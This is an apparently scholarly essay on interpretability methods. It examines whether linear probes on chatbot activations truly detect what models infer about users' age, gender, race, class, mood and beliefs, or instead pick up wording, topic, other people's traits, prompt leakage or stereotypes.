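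Shuffling labels across whole conversations doesn't expose an overly powerful probe on held-out data, since no probe can predict new labels drawn at random. Hewitt and Liang's version can expose one because the words in the test text keep the tags they had in training.

Two recent studies show that passing a shuffled-label control is weak evidence that a probe detects more than wording. In Bollepally and colleagues' emotion data, a probe trained on shuffled labels scored 10.6 percent, close to the 10 percent expected by chance, but a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6 percent. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the shuffled-label control also stayed near chance, but a classifier given only the text matched or beat the probes in some models and layers.

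Researchers can test whether a probe relies on a particular cue by shuffling the labels in a way that keeps the cue's relationship to them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing position. One of the controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which keeps the relationship between position and success but removes any other pattern. Probes trained on the real labels still did better in all 50 comparisons at the layers the paper focuses on. For user attributes, researchers could shuffle labels only among conversations by the same writer, or among those that share a telltale phrase, though this method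 can only test cues that someone has thought of.

#### Untrained networks

Another control is to run the same probe on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing about people, so any information the probe extracts comes from the input and the architecture. Hewitt and Liang report that a probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on part-of-speech tags when the layers above ELMo's word vectors were untrained, less than one percentage point below the 97.2 and 96.6 percent reached on ELMo's two trained layers.

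*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. It reports that a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews somewhat better than chance from BERT, another early language model, after all its weights had been randomized. This is possible because the activations of a randomized network still carry information about the words in its input. The paper recommends using randomized networks as a baseline for interpretability methods in general. It also suggests milder baselines, such as randomizing one block of layers or using a partly trained model.

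A randomized Llama-2-Chat would probably also pass some trace of a user's words to the last token, and a probe might predict age from it. But a trained model most likely preserves the words much better, so a probe could score higher on the trained model because that model represents the user or just because it keeps more of the wording. The wording floor is the harder test here, because its classifier gets all the words directly.

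Training may have added useful information even when a probe scores about the same on the trained and untrained networks. On real tags, the probe on ELMo's second layer beat the one on the untrained network by only 0.3 points, but on random tags it scored about 65 percent, compared with 76 for the untrained network. Words were evidently harder to recognize in the trained layer, so Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe must have relied on something else to do as well on the real tags.

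#### Conditional probing

The same problem affects any comparison that subtracts a baseline's score from a probe's. Suppose that in a set of 100 conversations, the words reveal the user's age in 90 and the activations reveal it in only 60. The probe would score far lower than a word-counting baseline, even if those 60 included the ten conversations where the words were no help. In those ten, the model would have added information about the user's age that the words lack.

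Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by training one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activations together:

gain = score(baseline + activations) − score(baseline)

In the imagined case, conditional probing gives a gain of ten conversations, while plain subtraction gives minus 30. The conditional probing paper used each word's vector before the model takes context into account as its baseline. With plain subtraction, ELMo's second layer seemed to have noticeably less part-of-speech information than its first (0.16 bits against 0.20). With conditional probing, the difference nearly disappeared (0.20 against 0.22).

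For a reading probe, the initial vector at the last token would be a useless baseline because that token is always "is". The natural baseline is n-gram counts from the whole conversation. Garg makes this kind of comparison for a model that plays the board game Othello, but not for user attributes. The control probes' scores below the floor therefore don't show that Llama-2-Chat's activations add no information beyond the words. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information if and only if it beats both a text classifier and always guessing the most common answer. By the reasoning of Hewitt and colleagues, the "only if" is too strict.

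Sometimes activations add no predictive value beyond word counts. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), word counts predicted the grade of evidence behind medical claims better than the activations did. Adding the activations to the word counts lowered the score by 5.6 points on average, and none of the 22 models showed a gain. The same activations had beaten, by 11 points, a weaker baseline that used the claim's length, its hedging and the frequency of its words. With only that baseline, the activations would have seemed to capture something beyond the wording. Garg recommends choosing the baseline before looking at any probe scores and, if no single choice is clearly right, reporting several from the poorest to the richest.

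Chen and colleagues' conversations and the weights of Llama-2-Chat are public, so anyone could run the combined test on user attributes. On the pooled conversations, the gain could be at most 0.02 to 0.08. Training on one writer's conversations and testing on the other's would allow a larger gain and stop the probe from relying on habits specific to one writer.

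## Does the probe read the user, or the topic, tone and other people?

Suppose the combined test did show that Llama-2-Chat's activations add something beyond the words. The addition might still not concern the user.

### Four readings of a positive result

Take the message "My dad is 84 and his pension doesn't cover the rent. What can he do???" and a probe that outputs "older adult". The probe may be responding to the topic of pensions, to the anxious tone, to the father's age, or to an age that the model has assigned to the writer. Only the last of these would be part of a user model, and here it would probably be wrong, since people with 84-year-old fathers are mostly middle-aged. Experiments can separate the four readings:

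| What the probe may respond to | Experiment | Result if it responds to nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Compare users from different groups who ask about the same thing | The probe can't tell them apart |
| Tone or style | Put the same tone in the user's own words and in a text the user quotes | The reading shifts equally in both cases |
| A trait of anyone mentioned | Swap who has the trait: "I am poor, my neighbor is rich" and "I am rich, my neighbor is poor" | The reading stays the same |
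| A trait assigned to the user | The same swap | The reading reverses |

*CG-Probes* (2026) studies probes that grade patients' queries and describes two ways to control for topic. Queries about liver metastases are easy to tell from queries about parking, so a probe could predict a query's grade from its topic alone. The paper therefore pairs each query with a higher-grade variant on the same topic, and puts each cluster of topics in only one of the training, validation and evaluation sets. The equivalent for user attributes is to compare a retiree and a student who both ask how to renew a passport. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports that models' answers differ more between users who discuss different topics than between users who discuss the same one, so topic is worth controlling for. But topic is also real evidence of who a user is, so a model may infer age from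 a question about pensions even if a probe fails on matched topics.

Minimal pairs, which differ in one deliberately changed feature, show which feature changes the probe's reading, but not why. An emoji might shift a gender probe's reading because the model has inferred that the writer is a woman, or because women's conversations in the probe's training data contained more emojis.

The best pairs change a detail that has no association with the label by itself. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts in which a user reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 mg of Tylenol or 8,000 mg, a dangerous dose. The early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no systematic difference in emotion, but in later layers the direction for "terrified" was more active for the overdose. The digit 8 isn't frightening by itself,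 so the model must have combined it with the rest of the sentence. A similar pair for age would be "I started school 6 years ago" and "I started school 60 years ago".

Swapping who has the trait tests attribution most directly. The two sentences about the neighbor contain exactly the same words, so any classifier that only adds up a weight for each word gives them the same score:

w(I) + w(am) + w(poor) + w(my) + w(neighbor) + w(is) + w(rich)

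Garg's word counter also used pairs of adjacent words, so it could learn that "am poor" marks one class. A good swap test therefore has to vary the phrasing.

A sound user model would take other people into account. Neighbors tend to have similar incomes, and having a husband is strong evidence that the user is a woman. Mentions of a spouse are particularly useful for testing whether a probe reads the user, because the word "husband" is associated with men even though having one suggests that the user is a woman.

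### One edit at a time

*What gives you away*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports 520 minimal pairs for user attributes. It replicates the probes of Chen and colleagues for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta, and adds one for mood. The author wrote 48 neutral messages about ordinary subjects such as travel, cooking and tech support, then changed one thing at a time in each. The ten kinds of edit included adding an emoji, adding slang, making the grammar more complex, writing "cheapest" or "five-star", and stating something about oneself.

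The author measured how far each edit moved the probe's logit, the weighted sum that the logistic function turns into a probability. Adding an emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Relative to random edits, this was the largest effect of any kind of edit on any attribute (z = 23.4). Explicit self-disclosure came next for gender (z = 14.2), followed by emotional framing (11.8), slang (8.9) and changes such as typos or lowercase (7.0). For education, complex grammar was the strongest cue (7.2), just ahead of self-disclosure (6.8).

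Adding one emoji changed the predicted gender in 15 percent of the relevant messages, always from male to female, and the predicted socioeconomic status in 25 percent. Moving the emoji from the end of the message to the middle kept 89 percent of the effect, so the effect doesn't depend much on how close the emoji is to the token where the probe reads. British spelling and expanded contractions had almost no effect on any attribute, so the probes don't respond to every change.

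The average emoji shift of 0.62 logits toward "female" is too small to flip a neutral message. A neutral message had a 0.94 probability of "male", a logit of about 2.75, and the average shift lowers that probability only to 0.89. The messages that flipped must have started closer to the boundary or reacted far more strongly than average. In an example about airplane turbulence, one emoji took the reading from 0.88 male to 0.90 female, a shift of about 4.2 logits, which is nearly seven times the average. Some statements also moved the reading more than a typical emoji did. For example, "As a mum of three" shifted it by 2.75 logits.

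When the probes were retrained on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B and run on the same pairs, the pattern of effects across edits and attributes was very similar, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the original model. The effect sizes varied more. For example, the emoji's effect on gender was 22.4 on Gemma but 9.9 and 9.4 on the other two.

The author calls the consistency between model families the most interesting result. It would be stronger evidence if the four sets of probes had been trained on different data. If they were all trained on the same synthetic conversations, and the women in those conversations used more emojis, then all four would respond to emojis, regardless of how each model represented its users. Training a word-count classifier on the same conversations and running it on the 520 pairs would show how much of the pattern comes from the labels. This seems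 the most useful addition to the study, and it would take little work.

### "My husband and I"

The most puzzling readings concern gendered words. These are the probabilities of "male", with the corresponding logits:

| Message | Probability of "male" | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| "As a dad of three" | 0.996 | 5.5 |
| "As a mum of three" | about 0.50 | 0 |
| "My wife and I" | 0.95 | 2.9 |
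| "My husband and I" | 0.97 | 3.5 |

"Dad" and "mum" move the probe's reading by equal amounts in opposite directions, as they should. The reading starts so far toward "male" that "mum" only brings it to even odds. However, "My husband and I" reads as more male than either "My wife and I" or a neutral question. A commenter suggested that an explicitly male word might raise everything that correlates with maleness. After further tests, the author agreed that the effect seemed to come from the gendered word. "My husband and I" consistently read about 0.56 logits more male than "My wife and I", and mentioning a brother, a sister or a gendered name also pulled the user's reading toward that person's gender. But "I have a husband" read as female.

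This is direct evidence that the gender probe partly picks up the gender of other people. It isn't evidence that the probe only adds up gendered words, because then "I have a husband" should also have moved its output toward "male". The model seems to draw the right inference from one phrasing but not the other. The author expects the effect to disappear in larger models, which is plausible, but the post doesn't test it.

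Another commenter asked whether the strong male default came from the probe rather than the model. The author replied that the probe's training data had equal numbers of men and women, so the probe shouldn't be biased. After one neutral message, the author also asked the model directly whether the user was male or female. The model answered "male" 78 percent of the time, while the probe classified the user as male 85 percent of the time. The author left open whether the difference was a bias in the probe or a gap between what the model represents and what it writes.

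A probe can read a neutral message as male even if the model has no view of the user's gender, and balancing the training data doesn't rule this out. The probe learns to separate conversations with signs of a male user from conversations with signs of a female user, and a neutral message has neither. If the synthetic women used emojis and warm phrasing while the synthetic men showed few markers, the probe would classify a message without markers as male. Changes in the probe's reading are therefore easier to interpret than its absolute level. The model's own answers suggest some male default, but the question forced it to choose a gender.

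A commenter also asked how accurate the readings were and whether the author had messages from people of known gender. The post reports good validation scores for the probes and a check on hand-written conversations, but no test on real users. The author also acknowledges that the main study used one small model and that a probe captures only part of what a model may represent about its user.

### Whose mood?

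In separate research, the mood probe only partly distinguished the user's emotion from the emotional tone of the conversation, so the author did not treat mood as a user attribute in the same sense as the others. One emoji changed the probe's prediction in half of the pairs.

Sofroniew and colleagues' work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests why a lasting mood may be hard to find. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over stories about characters who felt it and subtracted the average over all emotions. These directions represented whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text, rather than one person's state over time.

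They also wrote eight messages in which the user's feeling differed from the one a good reply would express, such as a cheerful announcement that the user had put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. Readings at the end of the user's message barely correlated with readings where the reply begins (r = 0.11). The readings where the reply begins predicted the reply's emotional tone much better (0.87 versus 0.59). A mood probe applied there could therefore mistake the concern the model is about to express for the user's own feeling. Gender and age have no such obvious counterpart in the reply, although a model preparing to write for a child might show something similar.

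The model connects emotions with people. In 16 texts of the form "Person A is calm but person B is angry", a later reference to one person reactivated the representation of that person's emotion in the later layers, while the representation of the other's emotion stayed low. The model retrieves this information when it is needed, so a probe at a fixed token may detect the emotion of whoever was mentioned last.

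Sofroniew and colleagues then tried to train a probe for a speaker's lasting emotion, using dialogues in which characters expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, the probe chose the right emotion out of 15 between 39 and 83 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But the passages in ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers concluded that it had probably overfitted to quirks of the training data. Nobody seems to have published this check for the probes of Chen and colleagues. It requires a large collection of real text and someone to read the top results, but no labels.

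### Does the model keep the user apart from other people?

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how models keep track of several people at once. In their prompts, a user described eight characters in four sentences each, and each description implied one of 15 traits, such as athletic or curious. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B to recover the traits from the activations at the end of each sentence. While the text described one character, the probes could recover both that character's trait and the previous character's. The probes for the current and previous characters used almost unrelated directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights.

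So at a single token, the model can represent two people's traits without mixing them up. This makes it more plausible that a chatbot can keep representing its user's trait while discussing someone else. However, the two directions stood for the person being described now and the person described before, and neither was reserved for the user. When users described themselves ("Me: I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles"), the model represented the trait the same way it represented a made-up character's. Bogdan and Lindsey also saw no special treatment of the user in two larger models.

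If Llama-2-Chat works like this, a probe trained on conversations in which users mostly talk about themselves might learn the direction for whoever is being discussed. It would do very well on similar conversations but assign the 84-year-old father's age to the person asking about his rent. The experiments used personality traits, not demographic ones, so this is a hypothesis about user attributes that the swap test would check.

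The same experiments show that a model can leave decodable information unused. The researchers changed whether the list contained a tall character and copied activations from one version into the other. Copying Alice's own sentence changed the model's answer to "Does their list include any character who is tall?" Copying the trace of Alice's trait from Bob's sentence had virtually no effect, even though a probe can read the trait there. The model did use the trace when asked whether two neighboring characters had opposite traits, so whether a model uses a representation can depend on the question.

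### Training the probe to ignore the neighbor

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, trained the probe on prompts that separate the user's attributes from other people's. They wrote 2,500 prompts in which users stated their gender, race (Black or White) and class (rich or poor), and also mentioned someone with different attributes. One reads: "I'm a woman, I'm White, I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." A probe that responded to the word "rich" no matter whom it described would do badly on these prompts. They also translated a quarter of the prompts into ten other languages, which makes it harder for the probe to rely on particular English words.

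They trained the probes on four models: Magistral 24B, Qwen3 14B, GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B. They measured AUC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. AUC exceeded 0.98 for all three attributes in the three larger models and 0.92 in OLMo. It depends only on the order of scores, so a male default like the one in the minimal-pair study wouldn't affect it.

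Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested the probes on harder phrasings, such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". A method that counts word pairs would find both "I'm poor" and "I'm wealthy" in that sentence. In another example, a poor Black man gives his seat to a user who is six months pregnant. They report that performance remained high. This is good evidence that the probes separate the user from other people for attributes that users state or strongly imply, and it is much better evidence than anything in the original study.

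They then applied the probes to prompts that gave only indirect cues. To test names, they put the 50 most common male and female first names in US census records into sentences such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". On Magistral, the AUC was 0.989 for gender and 0.984 for race, based on last names.

Across 50 jobs from US labor statistics, the probe's average gender reading had a rank correlation with the share of women in each job of 0.87 for Qwen, 0.82 for GPT-OSS and 0.79 for Magistral. The class readings followed hourly wages less closely, with correlations of 0.70 for GPT-OSS, 0.43 for Magistral and 0.40 for Qwen.

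A word counter trained on the same prompts couldn't link nursing to women, because it can't learn that most nurses are women from statements such as "I'm a woman". The link must come from the language model. Training on such statements avoids the main objection to the probes of Chen and colleagues, which could have learned these associations directly from their training conversations.

### A belief about the user, or an association between words?

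The language model's contribution could still be an association between words rather than a conclusion about a person. Word embeddings, an older method that does not represent a user, already had such associations. They give each word a single fixed vector, learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) reports that in popular embeddings, computer science terms were closer to male names than to female ones. In *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018), the gender associations of 62 occupations correlated at 0.57 with the proportions of men and women in those jobs in the United Kingdom.

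The correlation of 0.87 for Qwen is clearly higher, but the two figures come from different occupations, countries and methods, so the difference doesn't measure what the chatbot adds. A fair comparison would place Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's 50 occupations on the gender axis of a word embedding and correlate their positions with the same labor statistics. That correlation would be a baseline for associations, as the word counter is for wording.

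It also matters whether a probe's gender readings follow the real share of women in each job or stereotypes about the job. If a chatbot inferred a nurse's gender sensibly, its estimate should match the real share of women among nurses. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) compared embeddings with both the share of women in each job and people's ratings of how stereotypically female the job was. When a regression included both, only the stereotype ratings still predicted the embeddings' gender association. Researchers could run the same regression on a chatbot's probe readings. They could also check whether women make up 90 percent of workers in jobs with a reading of 0.9, which a rank correlation doesn't test.

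Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the readings with stereotypes. In their survey, 398 Americans placed 59 items, such as sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. They kept only pairs of items that people had clearly distinguished. GPT-OSS put about 80 percent of these pairs in the same order as people did for gender and race, and 68 percent for class, where chance is 50 percent. Its class ordering was close to chance for clothes (51 percent) and music (53 percent). They also found that OLMo's gender readings for occupations closely followed how often women appeared in those occupations in its training data (r = 0.80). They acknowledge that this mirrors the classic findings about word embeddings, but argue that their models hold the stereotypes about the user.

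The training with third parties gives that argument some support. The probe's direction responds to what users say about themselves and much less to what they say about their neighbors, and names and occupations move the activations along that direction. But the example prompts for occupations mention only the user's own job, as in "I work as a nanny, preparing healthy meals and snacks for the children". The examples lack a comparison such as "My neighbor works as a nanny". If the probe reads a belief about the user, this sentence should hardly change the gender reading. If it reads an association with the word "nanny", the reading should move about as far as when the user is the nanny. A probe that has learned to discount "my neighbor is rich" could still fail this test, because its training prompts stated the neighbor's attributes outright.

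### When stereotypes outweigh what the user has said

In the conflicting conversations of *Reading Between the Prompts*, users stated one attribute and then asked six questions about items associated with another group. The probes had learned only from introductions, so they could not have picked up from their labels that miso soup is a stereotypically Asian food. The researchers tested Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and averaged the probes' predictions over each model's last five layers. These are some of the results after the sixth question:

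| Model | User's stated group | Items associated with | Probe gives stated group, neutral items | Probe gives stated group, stereotyped items | Probe gives stereotyped group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Black | Hispanic people | 100% | 24% | 74% |
| Gemma | Black | white people | 100% | 97% | 3% |
| Gemma | Male | women | 100% | 56% | 41% |
| Llama | Female | men | 91% | 55% | 39% |
| Llama | Black | Hispanic people | 100% | 99% | 1% |
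| OLMo | Male | women | 81% | 42% | 0% |

On Gemma, the paper reports that the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56 to 74 percent of conversations and the stated group in 24 to 39 percent for non-binary users, white users, and users who mentioned stereotypically Asian or Hispanic items. On Llama, the probe mostly still identified users' stated race, but not their stated gender. On OLMo, the probe stopped classifying many of the men as men but classified none of them as women, so a drop in the stated group isn't enough to show that the probe follows the stereotype.

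These results favor a real inference in one respect, because the model had to link the items to the group itself, and the users said they liked or did these things themselves. But someone who has read "I am a black woman" shouldn't conclude from six questions about food and hobbies that the writer is Hispanic. A reading that does this looks more like a running total of associations, in which six later cues outweigh a single early statement. It could also be a bad inference, since these are fairly small models.

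In conversations without any demographic cues, the probes correctly gave "no information" right after a neutral introduction. But after six questions about neutral items, Gemma's age probe classified every user as a child, and its gender probe classified the user as male in 61 percent of conversations and female in 36 percent. The probes had trained on introductions of a sentence or two, so longer conversations may have been too different from their training data. This could also explain some of the readings in the conflicting conversations, but not why they moved toward the particular group whose stereotypes appeared.

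The researchers also measured surprisal, which is higher for next words the model gives a lower probability, after the same added text, "I think the race of this user is". When Asian users talked about stereotypically Hispanic items, Llama's probe still gave "Asian" 99 percent of the time. By surprisal, "Hispanic" was the most likely group in 84 percent of the same conversations. Both methods are supposed to measure the model's view of the user, so at least one must be measuring something else. Surprisal could respond to the topic, since a conversation about Hispanic food makes the word "Hispanic" more likely whoever is speaking.

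The models' answers suggest a weaker effect than the probes do. When asked "What is my race?", Gemma never named the stereotyped group in the conflicting conversations. But it repeated the race the user had stated less often, correctly naming Black users' race 72 percent of the time after neutral items and 18 percent after stereotypically Hispanic items. Indirect questions, such as a request for a story about the user's favorite hobby, showed more of an effect. After stereotypically male items, 8 percent of Gemma's answers to women mentioned only the male group, compared with none after neutral items. Its probe had classified 29 percent of these women as men.

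## Can the prompt around a conversation leak or create the answer?

Before a conversation, a chatbot usually receives a system prompt with the operator's instructions, and sometimes stored notes about the user. Researchers who use a reading probe also add a sentence at the end of the conversation. This text can produce a high probe score even if the model infers nothing about the user while it answers. The system prompt may state the attribute outright. Test conversations may be near-copies of training conversations because both came from one template. The added sentence may also make the model infer an attribute that it would not otherwise have inferred.

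### When the prompt states the attribute

Some chatbots keep notes on their users ("retired teacher, two grandchildren") and insert them into later conversations. A system prompt may also describe the audience, as in "You are a homework helper for 12-year-olds." A probe that then outputs "older adult" or "child" may be detecting a fact stated in the prompt. This is not an error for a dashboard, since the model does have the information, but it isn't evidence that the model infers age from how people write. Results from training data whose system prompts deliberately state the attribute aren't evidence of this either.

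A probe trained on explicit cues may not recognize subtler ones. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* tested this by putting sentences that signal one of 13 attributes before 100 ordinary requests. Probes trained on these examples had a macro-F1 score (which counts all classes equally) of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar examples, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on conversations without inserted cues. Probes trained on conversations without inserted cues scored 0.70 to 0.72 on the same kind of conversation.

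The gap is large, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. The labels for the conversations without inserted cues were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, so a low score means disagreement with those answers. Adversarial prompts also made up more than half of that collection, and they differ from ordinary requests in many ways besides the missing cue.

To find out how much a stated fact contributes, researchers can run every conversation with an empty system prompt, with one that states the correct class, and with one that contradicts it. If z(s, c) is the probe's logit for "older adult" with system prompt s and conversation c, then

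prompt effect = z("the user is 70", c) − z("the user is 10", c)

conversation effect = z(s, older adult's conversation) − z(s, child's conversation)

A probe that detects only the stated fact has a conversation effect of zero. Most probes would presumably show effects from both the stated fact and the conversation, and the important result is their relative size.

An empty system prompt removes any statement of the user's attribute but doesn't guarantee a neutral starting point. Some chat formats insert default text when the researcher supplies none, and the probe may have its own default, like the male default in *What gives you away*. Researchers therefore also need the probe's reading on a conversation with no cues about the attribute. With synthetic data, they should check that the context no longer includes the instruction telling the generating model whom to play.

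### Near-copies in training and test data

A random train/test split can put conversations generated from the same prompt in both sets, so the held-out conversations aren't really new to the probe. Suppose a dataset contains 200 conversations generated from the instruction to play a 70-year-old gardener. A random 80/20 split puts about 160 of them in the training set and 40 in the test set, and the probe can classify those 40 correctly by recognizing details of the gardener persona.

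Chen and colleagues found no duplicate conversations in their data, which rules out exact copies on both sides of their split. But they balanced the split only by class, so conversations with much the same persona or topic could still fall on both sides. Garg's word counter used the same kind of split, so near-copies could have raised its score as well as the probes'.

Memorization of this kind usually goes unnoticed because it produces correct answers, but Garg found a case where it produced wrong ones. Garg took a word-based classifier trained on statements that place cities in countries and tested it on the same statements with "not" inserted, which made the true ones false and the false ones true. The classifier scored 0.35, well below the 0.5 expected by chance, because it had memorized pairs of cities and countries and repeated their old labels. If the reworded statements had kept their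 original labels, the same memorization would have raised the score.

The remedy is to split by template, keeping all conversations from one template, persona or generation prompt on the same side. This removes cues specific to one template, but not cues that templates share. Two of Garg's other examples may show the difference. Spelling explained only 16 percent of the variation in works' release dates when the split kept each creator's works together. For places in New York City, spelling still explained 33 percent of the variation in location under a similar grouping, plausibly because names in different groups share borough names and numbers. Likewise, holding out the gardener doesn't help much if every other older adult in the dataset also mentions grandchildren. Holding out everything written by one generating model, as Garg did for the word counter, is stricter.

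### What the added sentence makes the model do

To continue "I think the age of this user is", the model has to combine any earlier clues about age into a guess. Training encourages this because text leading up to someone's age is usually followed by a plausible one.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the added sentence can't change anything the model computed before it. The sentence starts a new computation, and the reading probe is applied to the result. A high score therefore shows that the model can infer the user's age when asked, but not that it had already done so while converting 350 °F to Celsius for the retired teacher.

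The sentence is the same for every conversation in the age dataset, so it can't reveal the label by itself, but it may create the inference that the probe then detects. Other methods force an answer more openly. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), users mention something about themselves, such as lifting weights, and ask for the infobox of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The infobox has fields for gender, country and religion, which the model has to fill in. The paper calls this dataset "relatively contrived" and uses it because its method can only trace attributes that appear in the output.

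*DAIQ* (2025) asks models to infer the demographics of whoever wrote a neutral question, where the right response is to decline. The rationale is that asking reveals tendencies that might otherwise stay hidden. That may be so, but a model might make such guesses only when asked.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured how much asking a model about its state changes a probe's reading. Their probes were for emotional and similar states expressed by the model, such as happiness or boredom, rather than user attributes. They ran eight models through 100 ten-turn conversations each and, at every turn, separately asked the model to rate its state. They then compared the probe's reading at the start of the answer with its reading at the start of the model's next reply in the original conversation, which didn't include the question.

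Readings taken with and without a question about the model's state differed by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. An unrelated question about the length of the previous reply moved the reading just as far. Readings at the start of consecutive ordinary replies had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between readings with and without the question about the model's state was 0.12. The reading after a question was therefore a poor guide to the state in which the model would have replied without it.

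A reading probe is less exposed to part of this problem because researchers train it on activations taken after the added sentence, so it can adjust to a constant shift. Martorell and Bianchi trained their probe on ordinary replies. But a constant shift would not have lowered the correlation.

Their unrelated question would make a good control for user attributes. Researchers could replace the usual ending with "I think the length of this conversation is" and train an age probe there. If this probe did as well as the reading probe, the information would not depend on asking about age. If it did much worse, asking would account for much of what the reading probe finds.

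Researchers can also probe at neutral positions, such as the end of the user's message (the control probe's position) or inside the model's reply. Chen and colleagues' control probes scored only slightly below their reading probes, but this is weak evidence that asking about the attribute adds little. Scores on their conversations have so little room to improve that an effect of asking would hardly show.

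### When the user changes mid-conversation

A project posted on LessWrong used the same added sentence to study how quickly a model detects that a different person has started typing. The project trained age probes on Llama-3.2-3B with 600 of the conversations GPT-3.5 had written for Chen and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote conversations in which one user sends two messages and a user from a different age group sends the next three.

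When the first user announced the change, the probe switched to the new age group almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new group, and was immediate for adolescents. The author concluded that the model's representation of its user adapts quickly.

The result has other explanations. In one unannounced change, a child asks for a story about a brontosaurus that learns to fly, and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines. A probe that responded only to the latest topic would switch just as fast. If the author added the sentence about age at every turn, as in training, the model could also guess the age anew each time, whether or not it had kept an earlier guess.

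The measure is also lenient because it counts the turns until the probe first predicts the new age group, even if later predictions change. Random guessing among four groups would produce the right one within three turns 58 percent of the time.

A reader objected that there was "some risk of probe leakage from the elicitation prompt and topic" and asked for results on conversations unlike the training data. The project reports accuracy on conversations from the original dataset, but gives no separate figure for other conversations. The author could address the objection about topic by having the new user continue the old user's topic, for example with a parent asking the next question about dinosaurs. Repeating the experiment with a probe at the end of each message could address the objection about the prompt.

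Some of the project's probes reached 95 percent accuracy, but when asked outright to choose an age group, the model overwhelmingly answered "child". That option came first in the question, which may have favored it. Still, the probe's success after the added sentence doesn't mean that the model can state the age correctly.

### Stored traits and lookup

Researchers can more easily test whether a model maintains a representation of its user by using something the user reveals once and doesn't mention again. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, used beliefs about 121 facts and common misconceptions, such as whether honey goes bad. GPT-5-mini wrote conversations in which the user believed the claim, disbelieved it or was unsure. After three to six turns on other subjects, the user returned to the claim with a neutral question. Kamdar trained probes on Qwen3-8B to predict the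 user's belief and, separately, whether the claim was true, and tested them on facts not in the training set.

| Where the probe was applied | User's belief: probe | User's belief: word counts | Truth of the claim: probe | Truth of the claim: word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the first message | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| End of the last message | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |
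| End of the last message, attention to the original statement blocked | 38–40% | not reported | above 80% | not reported |

Kamdar takes the probe's lead over a word counter, 81.7 to 57.9 percent, as a sign that the probe detects more than wording. This baseline seems too weak for that conclusion. The turns on other subjects add irrelevant words, which makes the word counter's task harder, but the first message is still in the conversation. A word counter that saw only that message got 86.4 percent, more than the probe got after the later turns.

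The blocking experiment is more informative. Kamdar prevented the last token from attending to the words that revealed the belief, in every layer, and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell close to the 33 percent expected by chance. The last token could still attend to the tokens in between, which could still attend to those words. If the model had been passing a summary of the user's belief from turn to turn, a probe should have been able to detect it through this indirect path. The result favors lookup, in which the model goes back to the original statement when the belief is needed.

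Lookup doesn't imply that the model inferred nothing earlier. While reading the first message, it might have concluded that the user believes honey goes bad, and stored that conclusion at the tokens that Kamdar blocked. Kamdar acknowledges that the experiment doesn't rule out a persistent state. The probe for truth shows that blocking didn't simply break the model, but the comparison is uneven because the model can judge a claim from its own knowledge if the last question mentions it again, whereas it can learn the user's belief only from what the user wrote.

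Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) describe such a mechanism in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters fill containers with different drinks, and asked what one character believes a container holds. To test what information was present at the last token, they copied its activations from one story into another. When they copied from the middle layers (34 to 52), the model answered with the other drink in the story it was processing. The copied activations must have contained a pointer to a place in the story, because a copied drink would have come from the other story. Copying from layers after 56 did transfer the drink. So the information stayed at an earlier token until the model retrieved it late in the computation. Prakash and colleagues suggest that marking information for later retrieval helps because the question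 isn't yet available while the model processes the story.

If user attributes work the same way, a chatbot could use the word "grandchildren" only when age becomes relevant, such as when the user requests an exercise plan. A probe at the end of a question about oven temperatures might then find no age, even though age would affect the exercise plan. A reading probe would find it in both cases, because the added sentence always makes age relevant. However, cues to age tend to recur throughout a conversation, unlike a belief that the user reveals once, so a summary of them might be more useful to a model. Researchers could repeat Kamdar's experiment with age by blocking attention to the phrases that reveal it.

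Kamdar also tried steering along the belief direction but found no reliable effects. The directions for different facts had cosines of only 0.1 to 0.2 with one another (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The model may have no single direction for what the user believes, or the directions may depend heavily on the text they come from.

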